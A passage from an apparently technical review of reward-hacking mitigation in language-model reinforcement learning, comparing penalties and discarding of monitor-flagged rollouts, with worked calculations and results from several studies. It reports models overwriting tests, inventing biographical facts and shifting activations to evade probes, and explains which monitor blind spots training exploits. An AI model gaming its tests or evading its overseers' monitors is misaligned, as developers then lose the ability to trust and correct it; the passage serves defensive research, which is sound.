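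Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for each setting. They tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward, varied the monitors' thresholds, and compared an all-or-nothing penalty with a graded one. The graded penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, which runs from 0 to 1, so even a rollout with a low score receives a small penalty.

To compare all these settings, they measured the monitor's share of the reward, defined as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking had emerged. The larger this share, the fewer runs ended in hacking or collapse, with a correlation of −0.65. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all. In those runs the model did not need to evade the monitor first, because exploits earned enough reward even with the occasional penalty. This is expected from the table of break-even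 rates, since halving the penalty on the standard probe, or setting its threshold so strictly that it catches 13% of exploits, leaves exploits advantageous on nearly any problem hard enough to be worth training on.

They recommend a low threshold, which gives high recall but many false alarms. The break-even rule only weakly supports that advice for their coding probe. Lowering the probe's threshold raises false alarms almost as much as recall, so the break-even solve rate falls only from 59% to 52%. Doubling the penalty at the standard threshold lowers it to 17%. A low threshold may also catch variants of the exploit that the model would otherwise move on to, a benefit the rule leaves out.

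The threshold mattered a great deal in the biography environment, where the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and the grader gives too much weight to the number of facts. The model learns to pad the text with invented dates and names. A penalty based on the standard judge had no effect. With a lower threshold, a stronger judge and easier subjects, the hacking rate fell by 86 percentage points, and removing either the threshold change or the stronger judge reversed much of this reduction. Accuracy recovered only partly. The share of claims that were verified was 0.11 without a monitor and 0.32 with the improved judge, compared with 0.49 in models trained without the loophole.

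### What false alarms teach

Because all tokens in an answer share one advantage, a false alarm on a correct solution lowers the probability of every token, including those in the import lines, the loop and the correct algorithm. According to *Steering RL Training*, this causes much of the loss in coding ability when developers penalize models based on an inaccurate monitor. Across the paper's penalty runs, the monitor's accuracy during training had a correlation of 0.75 with final coding performance.

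The kind of damage false alarms do depends on whether they are random. Random false alarms hit all honest answers equally often, so they add noise but don't, on average, favour one kind of honest answer over another. At a solve rate of 20%, a correctness reward of 3.0 has a standard deviation of 1.2 within a group, so after normalization a correct answer scores 3.0/1.2 = 2.5 higher than an incorrect one. Adding a penalty of 3.0 to a random 10% of honest rollouts raises the standard deviation to 1.5 and cuts that gap to 2.0. If the same penalty hits 30% of honest rollouts, the gap falls to 1.6. Doubling the penalty while keeping false alarms at 10% cuts it to 1.4, so an oversized penalty with a fairly good monitor can weaken the learning signal more than a normal penalty with a poor one.

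When false alarms are systematic, the model learns to avoid whatever triggers them. If a judge treats printing intermediate results as suspicious, honest answers with print statements score below honest answers without them, and the model learns to leave the print statements out, which is harmless. But hard problems often need long, intricate code, and if the judge treats such code as suspicious, the model learns to write short, simple code that fails.

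*Steering RL Training* suggests scoring individual tokens as a remedy, so that the penalty would apply only to the line that overwrites the tests. This requires a monitor that can identify which tokens make up the exploit, and the post acknowledges that such monitors are hard to build for realistic hacks.

Even a correctly placed penalty carries less information than a reward, because it marks a token to avoid without identifying a better one. The model converts raw scores, called logits, into a probability for each token. When the update lowers the probability of a token i, it lowers that token's logit in proportion to 1 − πᵢ and raises the logit of each alternative j in proportion to πⱼ, where π is a token's current probability. The freed probability therefore goes mostly to tokens that were already likely.

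Early in a run this works in the developer's favour. If the model has finished its solution and would stop there 95% of the time, penalizing a rollout that went on to define `run_tests()` mainly makes stopping more likely. Once the model begins that definition 95% of the time, the same penalty moves the token's own logit by only a nineteenth as much, since 1 − πᵢ has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. A habit that has taken over is therefore hard to remove by penalizing samples of it. (In a real network, tokens share weights, so an update also affects similar contexts in ways that this calculation ignores.)

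### When giving up pays best

The break-even rule compares exploits with honest attempts, but a model can also avoid both. An answer that compiles and makes no attempt at the problem earns 0.5, and if the monitor never flags such answers, it keeps all of it. An honest attempt does better only if sR > qP. The penalty must therefore be large enough to deter exploits and small enough to keep honest attempts worthwhile:

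$$\frac{(1-s)\,R}{r-q} \;<\; P \;<\; \frac{s\,R}{q}$$

No such penalty exists when s is below q/r. This minimum solve rate is 5% for the Qwen3 235B judge and 19% for the standard probe. For the probe at its looser threshold, it is 45%, more than twice the model's initial solve rate. At that initial rate, a penalty large enough to make exploits unprofitable under the looser threshold also makes genuine attempts to solve the task unprofitable.

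Some runs did end this way. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate if it shows no reward hacking but its correctness falls below half the untrained model's rate. With a graded penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated. The average penalty at the start of training was close to the correctness reward, so a typical correct solution received a total reward of about 0.5 and a typical failed attempt without hacking about −2.5. One collapsed run answered a problem with a function that returned its input. The monitor gave this answer a score of 0.03, which at double weight would subtract 0.18 and leave a reward of 0.32, almost as much as for a typical correct solution and far more than for a typical failed attempt.

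In the run that Wong and colleagues describe in most detail, nearly all of the flagged rollouts were false alarms. Around step 250 the answers collapsed, and correctness and penalties fell to zero together. Other runs ended in empty responses, pages of blank lines, garbled text, or a program that printed "Hello, world!". Wong and colleagues count these collapses as a form of monitor evasion, since the model had found a kind of answer that the monitor did not flag.

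Such collapses are rare outside the harshest settings. They occurred in 12 of the 670 training runs, all in the coding environment. Two of the 12 came from partial credit, where answers grew until they hit the length limit. GRPO spreads a negative advantage over all the tokens of an answer, so a long failure is discouraged less per token than a short one. Wong and colleagues think this known bias played a minor part in those two runs. The rarity of the other ten suggests that the upper limit on the penalty matters less in practice than the formula implies. A model that starts out attempting every problem must produce non-answers by chance before training can reinforce them. A graded penalty makes these chance non-answers more likely to matter, because it ranks even unflagged answers by how innocent they look.

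### Flat penalties with exact detection

If the detector raises no false alarms, the only question is how much reward to leave for a caught exploit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with a number puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test. It can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Because the puzzle is easy to check, the experimenters know exactly which passing answers are exploits.

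They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions written by another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to contain exploits. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate above 96%. In further runs, they subtracted 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from each exploit's reward of 1. An exploit therefore always earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0. By the break-even rule, exploiting also had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on puzzles with solve rates below 75%, 50% and 25%, respectively.

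All three penalties held the hacking rate below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of puzzles solved honestly kept rising during training. Penalties this small would probably fail on the LeetCode problems, which the model can rarely solve. The puzzles are easier, and a model trained from a set of examples with every cheating solution removed learned to solve about 78% of them. Removing those solutions once, before training, also held the hacking rate near zero throughout and worked better than any of the penalties.

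The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests and measured the share of passing solutions that hardcoded the answers. As the penalty grew, this rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCode problems. The model's rate on HumanEval was 0.03 before training, so the penalty removed most, but not all, of the increase. A language model labeled the solutions, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

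Anthropic has tested penalties against a more serious kind of transfer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated settings. Khalifa and colleagues report that this misbehavior included cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code. According to *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on a ground-truth monitor effectively limited this spread, but this result also depends on a detector that makes no errors.

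### Penalties based on the model's own activations

Wu and Tang's method, *Advantage Modification*, requires neither an exact detector nor examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence describing gaming a measure and the other doing the job properly. They used 60 of the pairs to compute the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence, which gives a "shortcut" direction. During training, a rollout's score is how far its activations point in that direction compared with the rest of its group. Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward, so the model gains nothing by lowering a score that is already below average.

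They tried two penalties for rollouts whose score lies z standard deviations above the group's average. The additive penalty subtracts αz from the reward. The multiplicative penalty multiplies the reward by 1 − ασ(z), where σ rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. The strength α was 2 in the main experiments. Each cell gives the hacking rate followed by the share of LeetCode problems that the model solved without access to the tests, both in percent.

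| Model | No penalty | Penalty from an LLM judge | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 / 1.2 | 31.6 / 8.1 | 64.8 / 4.2 | 24.9 / 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 / 1.9 | 23.6 / 4.3 | 47.8 / 3.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 / 11.5 | not tested | 47.9 / 13.2 | 18.1 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 / 14.0 | not tested | 44.0 / 16.2 | 16.0 / 24.5 |

Wu and Tang chose α by its results on Phi-4-mini, so the other three models are the fairer test. They attribute the multiplicative version's success to its focus on rollouts with high rewards. A simpler explanation is that it penalizes exploits more heavily. Their rewards are the same as in the test-overwriting environment. An exploit one standard deviation above the average keeps 1.5 under the additive version, three times the reward of an honest failure, but gets −1.6 under the multiplicative version. When Wu and Tang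 halved α to 1, the same exploit would have kept 0.94 under the multiplicative version, again more than an honest failure, and the hacking rate on Phi-4-mini was 84%.

False alarms should do considerable harm here, because some rollouts in every group score above average even when none of them is an exploit, and at α = 2 the multiplicative penalty takes away their whole reward or more. Yet in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the LeetCode problems with this penalty and 15.2% without it. The additive penalty is milder towards a correct solution with a slightly raised score, but with it the model solved only 12.7%. The published description of the method does not explain these results. It says the activations come from the last token of the prompt, which would give all sixteen rollouts the same score and penalize none of them, so the experiments presumably used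 activations from the answers.

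## Discarding: why hacking can spread after every flagged rollout is dropped

A model can learn to exploit the grader even if no exploit ever contributes to the policy update. Wong and colleagues ran training with ten seeds in the test-overwriting environment and screened rollouts with their ground-truth monitor, which caught every exploit and raised no false alarms. Exploits still came to outnumber correct solutions in four of the ten runs.

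*Steering RL Training* had found a milder version of the same problem. Its models hacked in 0.9% of their evaluation answers after ground-truth screening and in about 0% after ground-truth penalties. Hacking was slowly rising in some of the screening runs, but there were only three, and they lasted 200 steps, half as long as the later ones. If hacking breaks out in four runs out of ten, there is a 22% chance that it breaks out in none of three runs, so the two results are compatible.

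### How the surviving rollouts favour overwriting

The ground-truth monitor does not flag correct solutions that also overwrite the tests, or failed attempts to overwrite them, so both stay in the batch. In the breakout that Wong and colleagues show in detail, these two categories made up most of the unscreened rollouts. They conclude that screening removes the exploits but, without a penalty, does not teach the model that exploiting is bad.

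Training still reinforces overwriting the tests after the exploits are discarded, even though a correct solution earns 3.5 with or without an overwrite. A worked example suggests why. Suppose the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and overwrites the tests in half of its attempts, regardless of whether its solution is correct. Of sixteen rollouts, two are correct with an overwrite, six are exploits, two are correct without an overwrite, and six are honest failures. A perfect monitor catches all six exploits. The table shows the total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, for the eight rollouts that overwrite the tests and for the eight that do not.

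| Response to the six exploits | Group mean | Total for rollouts that overwrite | Total for rollouts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward | 2.375 | +9.0 | −9.0 |
| Drop | 1.7 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Cancel the reward (penalty 3.0) | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty 6.0 | 0.125 | −9.0 | +9.0 |

After screening, the push towards overwriting is still 40% as strong as with no monitor. Screening removes the six wrong solutions that overwrote the tests, but the six wrong solutions that did not overwrite them remain, with negative advantages. Every remaining rollout that overwrote the tests succeeded, while three quarters of those that left the tests alone failed. This difference arises because screening removed the overwrites that came with wrong answers, not because the model solves more problems when it overwrites.

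Botched overwrites weaken this effect without reversing it. If the model solves a problem at rate s, and a share k of its wrong solutions with an overwrite fail their own tests, then the surviving overwrites pass at a rate of

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,k}$$

This is higher than s whenever k is below 1. At a solve rate of 20% with half of the wrong overwrites botched, a surviving overwrite passes 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest attempt. As the model gets better at writing test functions that always pass, k falls and the gap widens.

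Once the model routinely overwrites, it also does so on problems it cannot solve, where this produces full exploits. Screening drops these, but its average update contains no term that lowers the flagged share. The botched attempts earn only 0.5 themselves, so they probably also spread as a side effect of the rewarded overwrites.

The same reasoning may explain why hacking didn't spread in six runs. At first, Qwen3-4B overwrites the tests only about once every four steps, so whether one of these early overwrites accompanies a correct solution is mostly luck. The bias also shrinks as the model solves more problems honestly, because overwriting is then compared with fewer honest failures.

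### A looser flag and its price

Wong and colleagues' remedy combines screening with a monitor that flags many more rollouts, so that screening removes many of the attempts along with the exploits. In the coding environment, the ideal version would drop every rollout that defines `run_tests()`. In the example above, this would leave two correct solutions and six failures, none with an overwrite, so training would no longer push the model towards overwriting. But it would also discard half of the correct solutions.

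The number of rollouts lost depends on when the developer starts discarding. At the beginning of a run, dropping every overwrite removes about one rollout in a thousand. The models that *Steering RL Training* left unmonitored for 200 steps overwrote the test function in about 93% of their evaluation answers. At that rate, dropping every overwrite would leave few rollouts to learn from.

A rule this exact also requires the developer to know the loophole, whereas a general monitor may flag attempts without being told to. The judge in *Steering RL Training*, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 67% accurate on held-out examples when only full exploits counted as hacks and 84% when attempts also counted. It evidently responded more to the overwrite itself than to whether the code was correct.

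Wong and colleagues tried looser screening in their medical and biography environments but not in the coding environment, where ground-truth screening had failed. For the medical task, they lowered the threshold of a probe trained to detect sycophancy. Its recall rose from 18% to 75%, but it also discarded 48% of honest answers, up from 10%. Combined with easier questions, the lower threshold reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points.

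In the biography environment, a similar change reduced hacking by only 9 points. The probe had a recall of 68% on the data used to set its threshold, but caught only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training. Replacing screening with a penalty would have worked slightly better. Looser screening seems to help when the monitor catches most of the exploits the model uses. Discarding a third of the honest answers doesn't make up for missing 70% of the exploits.

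### Over-screening

An imperfect monitor also leaves some full exploits in the batch, and each earns the full reward. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which hacking broke out despite screening with a probe. The probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply. The share of dropped rollouts climbed past 50%, and soon the exploits the probe missed made up the vast majority of each update.

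The post attributes this to the shrinking batch. Correct solutions are rare on these problems, so most of the remaining rollouts are failures with low rewards, and a few missed exploits become the main examples of success. The post adds that this can make hacking spread within a few steps even if the monitor stays accurate. The run is not evidence for this, because the probe's accuracy did fall, but a calculation with a fixed monitor supports it. In the calculation, the monitor always catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and 20% of honest attempts succeed. The table shows what remains of a step of 256 rollouts as exploits become more common.

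| Exploits written | Rollouts dropped | Missed exploits kept | Correct solutions kept | Failures kept | Exploits as a share of kept rollouts that earned 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 2 | 43 | 173 | 4% |
| 160 | 154 | 16 | 17 | 69 | 48% |
| 224 | 205 | 22 | 6 | 23 | 80% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but by the last row, four out of five successes in the update are exploits. A penalty that cancels the reward would have kept the 202 flagged exploits in the comparison with a reward of 0.5 each, and those low rewards would have offset the 22 exploits the monitor missed.

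For this reason, screening has no counterpart to the break-even rule for penalties. With a large enough penalty and a reasonably accurate monitor, the average exploit earns less than the average honest attempt. Under screening, every exploit that remains in the update has earned 3.5, and no honest attempt can earn more. A better monitor misses fewer exploits and so slows the spread, but unless it is perfect, it never reverses the push towards the exploit. Many runs may still end before the exploit takes hold.

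One of the screening runs with the Haiku judge went wrong in a similar way. The model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens on average, far longer than in other runs, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The judge began to flag nearly everything, and exploits made up almost 100% of what it let through. During training, this judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits, but its overall accuracy was about 50%, so it must have flagged many honest attempts. Two of its three screening runs ended in hacking.

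A developer can watch for this failure without knowing which rollouts are exploits, by tracking the share of rollouts dropped. If that share rises suddenly, either exploits are spreading or the monitor has started to flag legitimate rollouts. In both cases, the next updates will use only the small, unrepresentative set of rollouts that remains.

### Effective batch size and the cost of resampling

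False alarms shrink the batch even when there are no exploits. The useful part of the batch shrinks proportionally more than the batch itself, because the model learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure.

Suppose the model solves each problem in a step 10% of the time, and the monitor wrongly drops ten of the sixteen rollouts for each prompt at random. With all sixteen rollouts, 81% of groups contain at least one correct solution, so about 209 of the 256 rollouts are useful, meaning they belong to groups with a learning signal. With six rollouts per group, only 47% of groups contain a correct solution, and about 45 rollouts are useful. Dropping 62.5% of the rollouts therefore reduces the useful ones by 78%. Random error in the update shrinks with the square root of the number of useful rollouts, so the update is now about twice as noisy.

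Discarding rollouts does the most harm on hard problems, which are the ones the model most needs to practise. At a solve rate of 20%, a group of six still has a 74% chance of containing a correct solution. At 5%, the chance is only 26%, down from 56% with the full group.

The developer can make up for the lost rollouts by sampling more. If the monitor drops ten of every sixteen rollouts, the program has to sample about 43 per prompt to keep sixteen, or 683 per step instead of 256. The monitor also has to check each one, which takes 427 more requests per step if it is an LLM judge. Wong and colleagues report that waiting for the judge was already the main reason some of their runs took longer than others.

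The extra sampling is affordable at this scale. A run in *Steering RL Training* that stored activations for a probe cost about $60, and it would cost about $160 even if the whole cost grew in proportion to the number of rollouts. The same factor of 2.7 would be a serious expense for a model that works on each task for an hour with tools. Resampling also doesn't reduce over-screening, because it leaves the ratio of exploits to solutions unchanged.

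### When being dropped is better than failing

An honest failure gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group succeeds, but a dropped rollout gets no advantage at all. On hard problems, this difference alone can make a detectable exploit more common, even if the monitor catches it every time.

Suppose the model gives only three kinds of answer to a problem, each with its own logit: a correct solution (2% of the time), an honest failure (78%) and an exploit that the monitor always drops (20%). Screening raises the solution's logit, lowers the failure's by the same amount and leaves the exploit's unchanged. Because failures are far more common than solutions, lowering their logit frees much more probability than the solution takes up at first, and part of the rest goes to the exploit. The exploit's share rises from 20% to 44% and starts to fall only once solutions are as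 common as failures. Cancelling the exploit's reward would lower its logit along with the failure's.

The effect is much smaller on easier problems. If the model's answers start as 20% solutions, 60% failures and 20% exploits, the share of exploits peaks at 22%. In a real network, all three kinds of answer depend on the same weights, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, which no published run has isolated.

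The same question arises whenever a training program discards rollouts for reasons other than hacking. Under *DAPO*'s masking of over-long answers, for example, a model that is about to fail could avoid the negative advantage by writing until it is cut off. If a program drops every rollout with a malformed tool call, the model is penalized less for making a malformed call than for finishing the task incorrectly.

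Whether the model gains from this depends on what the program does with the rewards of the dropped rollouts. A cut-off answer usually earns a low reward. If that reward stays in the group mean, it lowers the mean, the advantages of the remaining answers add up to more than zero, and training favours finishing in time. If the program leaves the reward out, this pressure disappears. Exploits earn high rewards, so keeping those in the mean has the opposite effect. A rule that works well for discarding over-long answers can therefore encourage hacking when reused for exploits. In *DAPO*, masking over-long answers raised the score on competition mathematics, which gives no sign that the model had begun to exceed the limit on purpose.

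### Filtering examples before reinforcement learning

Developers can also discard exploits from the examples on which they fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues removed only about 190 of 15,599 examples, and this held hacking near zero on their number puzzles, even though the loophole stayed open during reinforcement learning and no monitor was running. The exploits were in the data because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed its tests.

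Filtering worked so well here because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not find the exploit by itself. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. It learned to hack from the fine-tuning examples and copied their method, disabling the check in the test file nearly every time. A smaller model that discovered hacking during reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number instead. In the test-overwriting environment, Qwen3-4B found the loophole in every unmonitored run on the standard problems, so clean examples would probably have offered less protection there.

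The filter also has to be thorough. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. With fewer exploits, hacking started later, but 5% was still enough to start it in most cases. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at all three levels. A filter that removes three quarters of the exploits may therefore only delay hacking.

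In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) removed every hack from their training examples, but fine-tuning on those examples still increased hacking. Their coding problems included incorrect tests, and a solution counted as a hack if it added a special case to pass them. They generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only those that did not hack, and fine-tuned models on them without the prompt. They emphasize that hacking increases even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

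Mislabelled examples probably don't explain the result. Azarbal read many of the 146 examples in the final dataset, searched the rest for suspicious words, and removed two or three hacks that the LLM judge had missed. The result also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and identifying the hack didn't require a judge.

The more likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. In half of the reasoning traces the model mentioned a test case, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. The final answers were honest, but fine-tuning also reinforced the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests. Commenters on the post suggested fine-tuning on the answers without the reasoning, which would test this explanation. Azarbal agreed the experiment would be valuable but had not run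 it.

The two studies differ most in where their clean examples came from. Khalifa and colleagues took theirs from o4-mini, which hacked only occasionally, when it could not find a real solution. The examples left after filtering were mostly ordinary attempts to solve the puzzle. Azarbal and colleagues took all of theirs from a model that had just been told to hack, so that instruction shaped even the honest examples.

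The effect also depends on how much the model hacks before training. Azarbal and colleagues' examples, written by GPT-4o-mini, increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. One reading is that fine-tuning moves a model towards the inclination to hack reflected in the examples, which was stronger than GPT-4o's and weaker than GPT-4.1's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples. Once it has started to hack, the rollouts that pass the monitor reflect that inclination, as the correct solutions with overwritten tests do. Screening should therefore work best if it starts before the exploit has spread.

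Filtering the reasoning as well as the result may help. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute how a few of the model's layers would have to change to make a given answer more likely. They compress each change into a short vector and sort the vectors into two clusters. Someone then reads sixteen examples from each cluster to find out which one contains the hacks. The method found hacks whose written reasoning looked sound, on tasks such as mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the problem's ID.

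Wang and colleagues used these scores to choose examples for rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on a selection of its own answers. Hacking fell, and the models came closer to those trained without a loophole but did not match them. The method becomes less reliable once more than 90% of answers are hacks, because the clustering tends to split the answers into groups of similar size. Like screening, it works better early in training.

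Rejection fine-tuning on correct answers also avoids the bias in the sixteen-rollout example. Two of the four correct solutions in that example overwrite the tests, the same proportion as in the model's answers overall, so training on only those four would not change the overwriting rate. Screening pushes the model towards overwriting because GRPO keeps the honest failures and discourages them, whereas rejection fine-tuning discards them along with the exploits.

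### What discarding spares honest rollouts

The main argument for discarding is that a false alarm removes a training example without teaching the model anything wrong. Suppose four of sixteen honest attempts are correct, and a monitor wrongly flags one correct solution and three failures. Without the monitor, each correct solution has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure −0.75, before division by the standard deviation. Discarding the flagged attempts leaves three correct solutions and nine failures, with the same advantages.

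With a penalty of 3.0, the wrongly flagged solution gets an advantage of zero, the same as an unflagged failure. With a penalty of 6.0, it gets −2.25 and an unflagged failure gets +0.75, so the monitor's four false alarms cause training to discourage a correct program and encourage wrong ones.

*Steering RL Training* found that screening reduced coding performance slightly less than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy. Wong and colleagues also recommend screening, particularly when the monitor is a probe, because a penalty can teach the model to shift its activations away from what the probe detects.

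The benefit is largest when false alarms are random. If the monitor keeps flagging the same kind of honest work, such as long programs, screening doesn't discourage that work, but the model is never rewarded for it. The model still learns from the short programs that pass the monitor, including incorrect ones. A developer using such a monitor should check which honest solutions it removes, as well as how many.

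## How each response selects for exploits the check misses

Training may replace the exploits that the developer can see with others that the monitor misses. The monitor has blind spots, which are kinds of exploit that it rarely flags. When the model writes one of these exploits, it usually stays in the batch and earns as much reward as a correct solution. Training makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely, so exploits in the blind spots become more common.

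Any of these steps can fail. A monitor has no blind spot if it tests for something that every version of the exploit must do, such as redefining `run_tests()`. The model may never write an undetected version if that version is rare or the run is short. Wong and colleagues sample 256 rollouts in each of 400 training steps, or 102,400 in all. A version that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear about ten times, but a one-in-a-million version would have only a 10% chance of appearing. Those odds improve if training on other exploits makes the rare version more likely. Repairing the grader removes the exploit's reward. On easy prompts, where most rollouts pass, a missed exploit's reward barely exceeds the group's average.

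### How strongly penalties and discarding select

Suppose the monitor catches one kind of exploit with probability r₁ and a stealthier kind with a lower probability r₂. Under a penalty P, the stealthier kind earns more on average, by

$$(r_1 - r_2)\,P$$

Under screening, an exploit affects the update only if the monitor misses it. Its advantage is then 3.5 − V, where V is again the average reward of the unflagged rollouts. Averaged over caught and missed attempts, the stealthier kind gets a larger advantage, by

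$$(r_1 - r_2)\,(3.5 - V)$$

Both responses therefore favour exploits that the monitor misses. If the developer leaves the rewards alone, detected and missed exploits earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either kind. Hacking then spreads freely, but it should stay about as easy to detect as before.

If all the code compiles, V is at least 0.5, so before division by the standard deviation, discarding never selects for missed exploits more strongly than a penalty of 3.0 does. In the earlier batch of sixteen, a missed exploit's advantage exceeds a caught one's by 3.0 if the developer cancels the reward, by 6.0 if the developer doubles that penalty, and by 1.2 if the developer discards caught exploits. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these gaps to 2.1, 2.3 and 0.8, so doubling the penalty adds little. Discarding selects much more strongly on hard prompts, because when hardly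 any rollouts pass, V is close to 0.5 and the gap before division is close to 3.0.

Unlike discarding, a large enough penalty also discourages caught exploits, and probably missed ones that resemble them. A penalty is therefore the better choice when the monitor misses only odd variants of a trick it usually catches. If the missed exploits use a different trick, the penalty does little to suppress them and still strongly favours them.

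### Random errors and systematic errors

Selection depends on the difference between r₁ and r₂, so a monitor whose errors are random doesn't favour one kind of exploit over another. Accuracy measured before training can't show whether the errors are random. For example, two monitors could each catch 90% of exploits in a test, with one missing exploits at random and the other catching every exploit of a common kind but none of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total. With a penalty of 3.0, exploits at first earn an average of 0.8 under either monitor.

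The average reward for an exploit stays at 0.8 if the monitor's errors are random. If the errors are systematic, the common kind of exploit earns 0.5 and the rare kind earns 3.5, so training shifts the mix toward the rare kind. Once the ratio of rare to common exploits has grown 81-fold, the initially rare kind makes up 90% of exploits and the monitor's recall has fallen to 10%.

This is probably why Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, whose errors are random, matched or beat the trained ones. A developer can't get the same benefit by adding noise to a real monitor, because the noise wouldn't remove its blind spots.

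The judge's errors followed patterns. Wong and colleagues used a language model to list features of the trained model's answers, then tested whether each feature was correlated with the judge's accuracy on exploits. Of 70 tests, 37 were statistically significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The correlations were all weak, at most 0.17 in magnitude. One feature associated with missed exploits appeared in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge.

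But only about half of the 24 listed features changed in the direction that selection would produce. The feature most strongly linked to misses fell from 90% of exploits to 64%. The judge clearly became less accurate during training, but these individual features do not explain why.

More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had looked similar beforehand. Letting a judge reason before scoring raised the accuracy of Qwen3 235B at the end of training but lowered that of GLM 5.1, so it was not a reliable improvement.

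### Whether discarding puts pressure on the monitor

Discarding can still give the model some incentive to evade the monitor, even though discarded rollouts contribute nothing to the update. To calculate the effect, suppose half of 200 rollouts contain a harmless phrase that affects only the monitor.

In one scenario, each half contains 40 exploits, 40 honest failures and 20 correct solutions. The monitor catches 90% of the exploits without the phrase and 50% of those with it, and raises no false alarms. In the other scenario, there are no exploits and 20% of rollouts succeed. The monitor wrongly flags a random 30% of the rollouts without the phrase and none of those with it. The table shows the total advantage of the rollouts that contain the phrase, before division by the standard deviation.

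| What the phrase does | Penalty of 3.0 | Discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Hides some exploits | +24 | +13 |
| Prevents false alarms on honest work | +45 | 0 |

Discarding teaches the model to use a phrase that hides exploits, a little over half as strongly as the penalty does. But it doesn't teach the model to look innocent in general. A phrase that prevents false alarms keeps more honest rollouts in the batch, but their average reward is no higher than that of the other rollouts, so training doesn't favour the phrase.

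This difference matters most at the start of a run, when exploits are rare and almost every flag is a false alarm. Even then, a penalty pushes the model towards whatever the monitor doesn't flag, whereas discarding selects for evasion only once the model is writing exploits that the monitor can miss.

### Representation drift

Training can make a probe miss exploits in two ways. The model may write kinds of exploit that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or the model's activations may change, so that the probe gives the same text a lower score than before.

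*Representation drift* measures the change in activations. The experimenters run a text written by the trained model through both the trained and the original model, apply the same probe to both sets of activations, and subtract the original model's score from the trained model's. If a text scores 0.7 on the original model's activations and 0.4 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.3, and more negative values mean more evasion.

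In runs that penalized rollouts flagged by the standard probe, the average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). In all the probe-penalty runs, hacking first spread through text that the probe misjudged even on the original activations, and drift followed after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. A developer who examined only the final checkpoint would find both the drift and the misjudged text, and could easily wrongly conclude that drift had let the hacking start.

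The drift was concentrated around layer 22, where the probe was reading. It was smaller at layer 18, absent at layer 9, and slightly positive at layers 27 and 35. A probe at a distant layer might therefore keep working despite drift, but this would not help if the text of the exploits has changed, because every layer processes that text.

It is less clear how the drift arises, since training does not differentiate through the probe. Training may reinforce rollouts that happen to have low scores, which also strengthens the internal patterns that produced those scores. Wong and colleagues present their finding as contrary to that of Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who also trained models against probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. By Wong and colleagues' account, the earlier work found that such training can produce either honesty or obfuscation aimed at the monitor, and that models shift their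 activations when the loss function directly includes the probe's score. In the test-overwriting environment, an ordinary penalty on the reward was enough to shift them.

Discarding flagged rollouts eliminated the drift, but models still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe already made. This fits the table above, where discarding creates no general pressure to look innocent but still rewards exploits that pass the check. Discarding brought no benefit with LLM judges. A judge reads only the text, so there is no drift to prevent.

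Drift can also occur without any hacking. In one run with a penalty from the probe at its looser threshold, the model never began to hack. The probe at first flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them honest, but by step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift was −0.2. On the run's own rollouts this looked like an improvement, because the false alarms had disappeared. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on exploits saved from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Such a probe would miss many exploits if the model began to hack later. (A probe built from the outputs of earlier hacked runs also suppressed hacking, yet drifted by −0.32 when the training data came in a new order.)

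### Monitor reward dominance
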